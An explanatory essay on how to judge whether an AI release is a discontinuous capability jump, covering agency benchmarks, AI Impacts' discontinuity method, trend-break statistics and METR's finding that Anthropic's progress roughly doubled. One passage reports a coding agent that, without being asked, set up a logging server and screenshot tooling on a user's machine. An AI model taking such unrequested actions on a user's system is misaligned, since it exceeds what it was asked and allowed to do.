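# What Would Count as a Discontinuous Jump in AI Capability: Agency and Broad Economic Usefulness

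## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting, a discontinuity, also called a step-change, leap or jump, is a single advance that puts some measure of ability well above what its earlier trend predicted. Forecasters disagree about which AI systems have made one and what a future system would have to do to make one. A common answer is that it would need agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps and correct errors on the way. Present systems have broad knowledge and reason well, but they seldom finish a long piece of work without help. On this view, they lack agency, and a system that had it would be useful across much of the economy.

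The gap is clear when exam results are compared with paid work. Most systems did poorly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of undergraduate-level knowledge, when it appeared in 2020. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the leading systems had close to perfect scores four years later. Researchers then wrote harder tests. One of these, Humanity's Last Exam, collects questions that specialists set at the edge of their own fields, and few people could answer many of them outside their own subject. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which it released in November 2026, scored 74.2% on this exam with the help of software tools, a figure reproduced in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

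The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 paid projects from professional freelancers. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the freelancers needed 28.9 hours on average, though half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. By mid-2026 the best system, Claude Fable 5 (an earlier model in the same line), passed on 16.1% of the projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Many of the projects are animations, floor plans and 3D models, which few offices produce.

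AA-Briefcase, a test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, more closely resembles a desk job. It sets projects that span several weeks, with the information scattered across thousands of chat threads, emails and meeting transcripts. Fable 5 also led on this test, meeting every criterion on 3% of the tasks, a strict standard because a single miss fails the task. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by reading several sources together.

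Suppose the successor to these models answers nine in ten of the examination questions and completes a fifth of the freelance projects, barely more than they do. Or suppose its examination score is the same as theirs, but it completes half of the projects. Whether either result would be a step-change depends on which measure one picks and how fast it was already rising. It may also depend on what buyers do once the measure passes a certain level, and test scores don't show that.

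### Models, benchmarks, agents and harnesses

In this field, a model is usually a large language model, a program with billions of internal numbers that its developers adjust by training it on enormous amounts of text. By itself, the model only takes in text and produces a continuation, piece by piece. It cannot open a file or send an email, but it can write a request for a person or another program to do so. A chatbot is a model that people use through a chat interface.

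A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The meaning of a score depends heavily on how much information the model is given at the start of each task. In GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, models produce reports, spreadsheets and slide decks from 44 occupations, and experts compare them blind with professionals' work. Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to parity, and Transformer observed that models did well when they were given the brief and all the data. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, provides less at the start. In its finance tasks, the system must find the facts in about 2,000 files. According to a second-hand account in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best of a much newer generation of models completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in law and in finance. The two sets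 of results can't be compared directly, because GDPval records a preference between two documents, GDPx records a pass or a fail, and safety filters lowered some GDPx scores. But the contrast does suggest that much of the work in a job is finding out what it requires.

Forecasters often use two summary measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

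An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools and the feedback they return. The model produces only text, so other software, called the harness or scaffold, turns that text into action. The harness sends the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model replies with a request, such as to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the record so far, and sends the whole record back, and the model makes its next request. This continues until the budget runs out or the model indicates that the job is finished.

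In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes what such a loop can do. He asked Claude Fable 5 to help with a display glitch in a web browser. Without being asked to, the agent built its own way to take screenshots and set up a small logging server on his machine to help resolve the bug.

An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. The Remote Labor Index team ran its models in harnesses that programmers use every day, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, which it extended so the models could operate graphical programs. One Useful Thing, a newsletter on using AI at work, says a good harness can make a model better at what it already does. A forecaster who tracks progress only by model name and release date will credit the model with some of the improvement that came from the harness.

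### Level shift, slope change and usefulness threshold

When Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated, one of the curves it fitted to the data allowed for "both a level shift and a slope change" at the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A level shift is a one-off jump after which progress continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate, without a single jump. People use "leap" for both, and also for crossing a usefulness threshold, the level of performance at which people start to hand over a kind of work to AI. Crossing that threshold need not show up in the capability data at all.

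A hypothetical example illustrates all three. A company releases one model each quarter, and the models' scores on an index have been rising by 5 points a quarter. An accounting firm tries every release on its invoices. Below 133 points, checking the output takes the firm more time than the software saves, so handing the invoices over is worthwhile only above that score.

| Quarter | Score | Gain on last quarter | Score on the old trend | Does the firm hand over its invoices? |
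|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 100 | No |
| 2 | 105 | 5 | 105 | No |
| 3 | 110 | 5 | 110 | No |
| 4 | 125 | 15 | 115 | No |
| 5 | 130 | 5 | 120 | No |
| 6 | 135 | 5 | 125 | Yes |
| 7 | 140 | 5 | 130 | Yes |
| 8 | 150 | 10 | 135 | Yes |
| 9 | 160 | 10 | 140 | Yes |
| 10 | 170 | 10 | 145 | Yes |

The level shift comes in quarter 4, when the score lands 10 points above the old trend. At 5 points a quarter, that is two quarters of progress at once. The lead stays at 10 points through quarter 7. The slope change begins in quarter 8, when the gain doubles to 10 points a quarter and the lead widens to 15, 20 and then 25 points. The firm changes its practice in quarter 6, when the index rises by its usual 5 points. To its bookkeepers, that is when AI jumped. Quarter 4 made no impression on them, but the level shift still mattered because, on the old trend, the score would not have passed 133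 until quarter 8.

The gain of 15 points in quarter 4 could be a level shift or the start of a much steeper slope, and nobody judging the release when it comes out can tell which without the following quarters' scores. Forecasters had this difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that an unusually large amount of computing power might explain the model's lead. In that case later models would fall back to a slower pace, and the lead would be mostly a level shift. In November, AP (2026) reported that the evaluation organisation METR had concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. A lasting doubling would be a slope change. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,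 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Usefulness thresholds are easier to observe, at least for users. Until late 2025, Willison used Claude Code but not as his everyday tool, because he had to correct it too often for it to clearly speed up his work. With Claude Opus 4.5, in November of that year, the results were usually right by default, and by January he was ready to rely on the tool for his actual work. He reports much the same of the models OpenAI released for its own coding agent in November. Two companies reaching the same point within weeks of each other looks more like steady progress reaching a threshold than a sudden invention by one laboratory, although one programmer's experience can't settle the question.

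### How agency came to be the missing piece

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answered questions about work well enough that people soon asked why it could not do the work too. On 30 March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program meant to make a language model do that. The user typed in a goal. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, broke it into smaller tasks, and the program worked through them by browsing the web and managing files. According to Fast Company, Richards had found that language models struggled with long-term planning and could not refine their approach in response to feedback, a diagnosis that forecasters still repeat today.

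Auto-GPT did not fix this. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried it and BabyAGI, a similar program, and found no practical task that either did well. Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, reported that it often got stuck in loops without producing a result and that many developers thought it unfit for production use. Auto-GPT had a goal, tools and a loop, which are the outward parts of an agent. The coding agents of 2025 have the same parts and work far better. Harnesses also improved in between, which may explain some of the difference, but much of it must come from better models.

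By the turn of 2025, forecasts disagreed about agents. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from that time, describes a slow and a fast path to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The essay defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow path, agents fail to find the information they need and lose track as they move between subtasks, and commentators are still announcing the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030. On the fast path, 2026 is the Year of the Agent.

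AI progressed quickly in programming. Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, and by December a few observers were calling Claude Code with Opus 4.5 AGI. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) called that an overstatement that hinted at something real. In 2026 One Useful Thing reported Epoch AI's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone for 14 hours at a cost of $251, built a software package that would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. Results are more mixed in other kinds of work, even inside the AI laboratories. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November 2026 showing that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks that concern inference, the running of finished models. Agency has come to look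 like the missing capability partly because knowledge stopped being the obvious obstacle, and partly because programming showed what happened when systems could keep going.

### Why the criterion has to come first

Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 44 models between them in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks. With that many releases, a forecaster who waits for each one and judges it by feel will find support for any view.

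Public impressions of AI progress can differ from the measured trend, as they did in 2025. Much of that year's public discussion was about whether progress was slowing down, and the year ended with claims that AGI had arrived. Transformer noted that over the same twelve months, the 50% time horizon of the best model METR had tested rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes. Transformer argues that ordinary ChatGPT users noticed little because they already had a model good enough for their questions, while the gains went into coding agents that most people never open. One Useful Thing describes an opposite illusion, in which people experience a steady doubling as "a series of shocks".

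Even a single score supports both stories. Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index, about double the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8, and more than six times the top score of 2.5% when the benchmark began less than eight months earlier. That score also means that clients would have turned down about five projects in six. Willison counts three inflection points in twelve months and says he cannot yet decide whether Fable 5.2 is a fourth or another increment. A release can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of November 2026, intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness.

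The remedy is to write down, before the release, which measure counts and how far it must depart from which trend. *What Indicators Should We Watch* did part of this by naming signs of the fast path in advance, including agents that can draft a marketing campaign by searching a company's own files, adoption beyond enthusiasts, and at least one major breakthrough a year. It predicted major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. But it attached few numbers to them. "Widespread adoption" of agents has no percentage, and one indicator is whether a model "consistently wows people", so two readers could disagree about which indicators had been met. In the invented series, choosing a rule settles the answer. Quarter 4 qualifies on the day of release if the rule is a lead of at least two quarters' progress over the old trend, but the answer is quarter 6 if the rule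 is that the accounting firm hands over its invoices, regardless of the size of the gain.

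## Discontinuity as progress ahead of trend

The quarter 4 score in the invented index arrived two quarters ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures historical jumps in technology the same way. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, wanted to know how often other technologies have jumped, as a baseline for what to expect of AI.

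### How AI Impacts measures a jump

The researchers start with a metric, such as the amount of cotton one worker can gin in a day, and collect the best values that people had reached at each date. For every new value, they work out how fast the metric had been rising before it. They take the average yearly gain between the previous value and some earlier one. The size of the jump, in years, is then:

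(new value − previous value) ÷ earlier yearly gain − years since the previous value

In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. Now an invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity.

Estimating the earlier trend requires the most judgement. The researchers assume a straight line or an exponential curve, which grows by a fixed percentage each year, unless the data clearly have another shape. For an exponential trend, the formula uses the logarithms of the values. They also decide where the trend begins. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, the rate since 1967 predicts the 1990s better than the rate since 1900. They do not expect faster progress after a single jump, but after two in a row they do, and they start a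 new trend.

A discontinuity is moderate if it equals ten to a hundred years of earlier progress, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It is robust if it clearly departs from a well-established trend. When the earlier values are few or scattered, any line through them is a guess, so a new point far from the line is not very surprising. A researcher judged robustness case by case, without a formula.

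### What the search found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity in at least one trend, and another 53 produced smaller or less clear discontinuities.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is among the ten. A converted bomber made the crossing at 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. This increase in the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean was equivalent to 351 years of progress at once. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could carry enough fuel to reach the other side.

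Another of the ten is a ceramic made of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. In 1987 it raised the record temperature for conducting electricity without resistance by as much as the previous trend would have in 140 years. Progress also sped up, from 0.41 kelvin a year before the discovery to 5.7 after it, so the slope of the trend changed as well as its level.

About a third of the trends contained a large, robust discontinuity. The share among technologies in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps by asking the public for examples, offering a bounty for them and looking through online images for abrupt graphs. The group describes its frequencies as only a loose upper bound.

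The collection includes two AI trends, and neither had a discontinuity of even ten years. One is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other is the error rate in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. AlexNet, a neural network, won that contest in 2012 and turned much of the field towards neural networks. AI Impacts found that AlexNet's result was less than ten years ahead of the trend, but based that trend on only the two previous years of results.

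### The formula applied to o1-preview

Epoch AI's table of dated ECI scores can be used to apply the formula to language models. GPT-4 set the record at 125.8 on 14 March 2023. By 20 June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had raised it to 130.0, an average gain of about 3.3 points a year. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, which scored 135.9. Before rounding, its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 5.85 points, or 1.78 years of progress at the old rate. That gain took 0.23 years, so o1-preview was about 1.55 years ahead of trend.

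That is a long time in this field. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. But o1-preview's jump was still far short of ten years of progress, the lower of AI Impacts' thresholds. It would have needed about 164 points to reach that threshold, and the best model in Epoch's table, which runs to June 2026, has 161.3.

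The 1.55-year figure also depends on where the trend starts. GPT-4 was so far ahead that it kept the record for nearly a year, and a trend that starts at such a high point looks flat. Claude 3 Opus took the record on 29 February 2024 with 126.9 points. A trend that starts there is three times as steep, and most of the jump disappears. The table below gives the result for both starting points, and for o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day as o1-preview and that scored slightly higher.

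| Start of the trend | Earlier rate (points a year) | o1-preview: years ahead | o1-mini: years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.3 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 10.2 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

The later start is easy to defend. Three models broke the record between Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview, each roughly half a year ahead of the trend since GPT-4. A researcher applying a scaled-down version of AI Impacts' rule about two jumps in a row would have started a new trend before o1-preview came out.

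The jump also would not count as robust. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-4, 121.4 to 133.4, is wider than the rise from GPT-4 to o1-preview, and the ranges for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview overlap. The scores are consistent with a real jump in September 2024, but about equally consistent with a faster pace that began some months earlier.

### Should the bar be lower for a fast field?

AI Impacts chose its thresholds for technologies with long histories, some going back thousands of years. Epoch's scores for GPT-4 and its successors begin in 2023, so a jump equal to ten years of progress would span several times the length of the record. No release could realistically meet that threshold, so it would not help distinguish one release from another.

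Measuring discontinuities in years of progress already accounts for a field's speed, because a year of progress is a bigger gain in a fast field than in a slow one. Two technologies that are both ten years ahead of trend have therefore departed equally far from their own past trends. But a fixed threshold in years becomes harder to reach as the field speeds up. To be ten years ahead, a model must score 33 points above trend if the ECI rises by 3.3 points a year, and 150 points above trend if it rises by 15 points a year.

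The right threshold for a discontinuity depends on why one is looking for them. AI Impacts was interested in discontinuities partly because an AI that arrives in a large jump is more likely to come sooner than predicted, to shift power and to be dangerous. Those worries are about how many calendar years people have to respond. If a regulator needs two years to write a rule, a jump of 18 months takes away most of that time, whether the technology is AI or shipbuilding. For the regulator, a threshold of one or two years makes sense in any field.

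Someone who only wants to know whether a release was unusual should compare it with earlier releases in the same series. Measured against the trend since GPT-4, o1-preview's lead was more than twice that of any of the three record-setting releases before it. Measured against the trend since Claude 3 Opus, it was only four months ahead. o1-preview would therefore clear a one-year bar with the first starting point but not the second, and lowering the bar would not settle which is right.

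### Cases that test the definition

Whether a technology is ahead of trend can depend on the metric. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in the energy they released for their weight. AI Impacts found no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness, though its evidence on cost is weak. The load a bomber needed to destroy a city fell almost overnight, but the price may not have.

Jumps were also more common in metrics that tracked a product's desirable features than in metrics closer to its purpose. Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked such features, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Six trends came closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could gin in a day. They averaged 0.3 discontinuities each, none of them large. Six trends is a small sample, and AI may be different, but this is some reason to expect more jumps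 in exam scores than in the share of paid projects that clients accept.

Whether a model is ahead of trend can depend on whether the trend is linear or exponential. Suppose the longest task that models can complete doubles every year, from 15 minutes to 30, 60, 120 and then 240. On an exponential trend, the last model is exactly on time. On a linear trend, the earlier gains average 35 minutes a year, so the last gain of 120 minutes equals 3.4 years of progress. It took one year, so the model is 2.4 years early. The next doubling, to 480 minutes, would be 3.3 years early. Measured against a linear trend, each new model looks like a bigger jump, even though the doubling time is constant.

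The SS *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, shows how much the choice of trend curve can affect the size of a discontinuity. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes, so it compared the ship with the Royal Navy's largest warships. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size, of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens towards infinity at a definite date. The warships' own discontinuities also disappear when measured against the hyperbolic trend.

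This does not show that the hyperbola is the right curve, because with enough freedom one can nearly always find a curve that passes close to a surprising point after the event. It is better to choose the curve's shape beforehand and then check whether the jump still appears on another plausible scale. AI Impacts checked AlexNet this way, using the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and found no ten-year discontinuity on any of them.

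If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once, AI Impacts does not count a discontinuity, because its formula subtracts the hundred years that passed. That is reasonable for a forecaster who trusted the long-run trend throughout, but people who grew up during the stall would see the jump as a discontinuity.

The size of a jump also depends on which values the data include. Suppose a metric rose from 400 to 600 between 1800 and 1900, stayed at 600 until 1999 and reached 800 in 2000. If the data include only new records, the previous value dates from 1900. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 100 years have passed, so the jump is zero. If the data also include the unchanged 600 for every year of the stall, the previous value is only a year old. The jump is then 99 years at the old rate of 2 units a year, or 198 years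 if the average rate includes the flat century. Entering a value only when it sets a new record avoids this problem. The choice matters for AI because the ECI record did not change for almost a year after GPT-4.

A jump on one benchmark may be luck, because companies now test each new model on dozens of them. If a model takes 50 unrelated tests and has a 2% chance of a freak jump on each, the chance of at least one such jump is about 64%. A company that announces only its best result could therefore report a jump with most releases. AI Impacts ruled out metrics that people could construct to contain a jump, for a similar reason. Its example is the amount of seltzer delivered each week to one researcher's street around the time her household discovered the cheapest grocer.

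Combining many tests into an index removes most of the luck in individual scores, but it can hide a real jump. In a simple average of 40 tests, a gain of 30 points on two of them raises the index by only 1.5 points. If those two are the only tests that require a model to finish a long project, the gain may matter more than anything else in the index. A forecaster who expects the next jump to come from agency therefore can't rely on the index to show it.

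The formula includes dates and scores but not costs. Suppose a company spends ten times the usual amount on training and its model lands two years ahead of trend. By the formula, that is a two-year discontinuity. But if the same scores are plotted against training computation, the new model may fall exactly on the trend line, because the company only paid to reach early what others would have reached later. Plotting by date is better for measuring how much warning people had, while plotting by computation is better for finding out whether anyone had discovered a new method.

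A lead of this sort is hard to repeat because the next one would cost ten times as much again, so it is more likely to be a level shift, as it may have been with Claude Mythos Preview. Higher spending also does not reliably produce a jump. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 18 times as much computation to train GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, below the 142.7 that o1, the full version of o1-preview, had reached two months earlier.

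### A definition from world output

Forecasters also argue about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would be slow, partly because someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself. He defined "slow" by growth in world output rather than by any measure of AI. As AI Impacts quotes his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

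At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Suppose growth in five successive years is 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%. Output more than doubles in the first four years, before the one-year doubling, so takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%, output rises by only about half in the first four years, and takeoff is fast. Even the slow path would be faster than anything in modern economic history.

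This test and AI Impacts' formula can give different results even in a simple economy. Suppose world output is the sum of human output, which grows by 3% a year, and AI output, which starts tiny and triples every year. By the time world output begins its first one-year doubling, it has grown by a factor of about 2.2 over the previous four years, so takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, world output grows by a factor of only about 1.7 over the corresponding four years, so takeoff is fast. AI output grows exponentially in both cases, so AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of zero every year. World output speeds up abruptly because AI output is too small to notice until shortly before it overtakes human output.

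A discontinuity in capability can also lead to a slow takeoff. A model could land 20 years ahead of trend on every benchmark in a world where firms need a decade to reorganise their work around it. World output could then double over four years well before it doubled in one. Takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test, even though it began with a larger discontinuity than any in the history of language models.

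Christiano's test is closer to what most people care about, since a model that doesn't change the economy has not changed much for them. But output also depends on how quickly firms adopt a model and on whatever else limits production, so an unexpected change in output need not come from an unexpected change in AI. The test also can't be used to judge any model until world output doubles within four years, which it has not come close to doing. Anyone who has to judge a release in the month it appears therefore has to rely on capability trends.

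## Whether recent models broke the trend

Forecasters have claimed two breaks in the AI capability trend since 2024. The first came with reasoning models, starting with o1-preview in September 2024. The second is in Anthropic's models, which METR estimates have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The evidence for the 2024 break is public and covers many developers. Much of the evidence about Anthropic is confidential, and some of it covers models the company has not released.

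### How to test for a break

The basic test compares two ways of drawing a line through the same scores. A straight line needs two numbers, a starting level and a rate of progress. A line with one bend needs four, because it also has a date for the bend and a second rate. The bent line can never fit worse, since it becomes the straight line when both rates are equal. A better fit is therefore not enough, and statisticians penalise each extra number. One common penalty is part of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

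BIC = n × ln(squared error ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, k is how many numbers are needed to define the line, and the squared error is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the line. The line with the lower BIC is preferred. To be preferred, the bent line must cut the squared error by more than 29% with 16 models, but only by about 17% with 40. With only a few models, the comparison can therefore detect only a sharp bend.

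In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight trend shapes by fitting them to four measures of AI capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a coding test. The shapes were a straight line, a line with at most one bend, a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen continuously.

The researchers judged each curve by its predictions, because a curve can fit old scores well and still predict new ones badly. They fitted each curve to the scores up to some date, measured how far it missed the scores from the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this. They also left out models one at a time to see whether that changed which curve did best. Because frequent releases can look like fast progress, the researchers prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in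 the days between releases. Their broad conclusions held in all four.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well. The data show that progress sped up, but not whether it did so once, in 2024, or has been speeding up throughout. Forecasters who agree on the 2024 speedup could still expect very different scores in 2028.

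WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. The other three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. These subjects therefore suit reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results. The evidence for a 2024 acceleration is strong for this kind of work, but Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

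A total can also start growing faster when none of its parts does. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. That revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. Something similar happens to a capability index when reasoning models replace non-reasoning ones.

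### How soon a change of pace would show

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty and a slope that reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model should score 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, and 95% if it is three units above. A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they have no test in common, as long as other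 models and tests connect them. The program doesn't use dates, so a steady rise in capability over time comes from the scores.

On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. In a simulation, the method detected a doubling in the rate of improvement about three months after it began. That is early, because the best model would then be only 0.14 units above the old trend, which is less than the spread of about 0.2 units that Ho and colleagues found among the ten best models of late 2025.

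A test that reacts to such a small gap will sometimes react to noise. As a made-up example, suppose the pace changes in one quarter out of 20, and a test detects 80% of these changes but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the other quarters. Over 1,000 quarters, it would give 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be real. When changes of pace are rare, even a good early test can give more false alarms than correct ones, so the forecaster has to wait for more models before trusting an alarm.

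### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and forecasters disagreed about whether it had broken the trend. Forecasting AI Futures estimated its gain at over eight months of progress in two months, which puts it about six months ahead of trend by AI Impacts' formula. That is about 7 points on the ECI, which had been rising by about 14 points a year. For comparison, o1-preview was either four months or a year and a half ahead, depending on where the trend starts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large claims about language models, thought Mythos Preview was near the trend.

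These views differ less than they seem to. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-4 extends 7.6 points above its score, which is more than Mythos Preview's 7-point lead. The range for a newer model may be narrower, but a person could still reasonably consider Mythos Preview a good but ordinary release.

The larger disagreement was about what would come next. If Mythos Preview was a one-time level shift, the best models of October 2026 would still be about 7 points above the old trend. If it meant that the pace had doubled, they would be about 14 points above it. Knowing what caused the gains might have helped to decide between the two, but Anthropic credited them to human research without giving details.

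Later estimates from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, favoured the doubling. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's document on the model's testing and safety, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5, a later model, gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's November figure was higher, at 1.9, because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The three estimates share most of their data, so they are not independent confirmations. But the new models kept scoring above the old trend line by a growing margin, which a level shift alone would not produce.

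### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether something would soon limit progress. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of what it could see, which included the scores of unreleased models, the growth of training computation, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, staff numbers, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, though some sensitive topics were off limits. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it free use of their models.

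METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic's redactions. In return for accepting the redactions, METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and they largely did.

The main published measurement is the growth of the AECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, well above the ratio of 1 that would mean an unchanged pace. However, the interval accounts only for the scatter of the scores around the trend lines. It would be too narrow if analysts had picked October 2025 because the trend seemed to bend there, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong things. METR's overall judgement was therefore less precise, in that it thought a doubling of the pace was likely but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

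Infobae reports that METR is cautious partly because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR used, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The AECI also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose success a program or a fixed rubric can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that most jobs involve other people and have no such test of success, and that AI agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole. Models that improve twice as fast on the AECI may be improving more slowly at ordinary office work.

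METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training computation. Anthropic's computing power was growing, but it had been growing before the speed-up too. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

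The 80% figure is much harder to check than the 1.9. Anyone with the scores and dates could recalculate a growth rate, but the share due to AI depends on what Anthropic would have achieved without it, and the public version omits most of METR's reasoning on that point. One published piece of evidence is a set of informal polls in which staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight.

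Even if the staff were right, the company would speed up by less than a factor of 12. Suppose a 100-day project consists of 60 days of work that AI makes 12 times faster and 40 days of waiting for experiments to finish. With AI, the project would take 5 days of work and 40 of waiting, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast. The staff's estimates are therefore compatible with METR's, but also with many others.

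Mowshowitz notes that METR's researchers had not predicted a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for METR's result. The estimate of a doubling was not unanimous, however. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes it to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

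### Why released models can hide a change of slope

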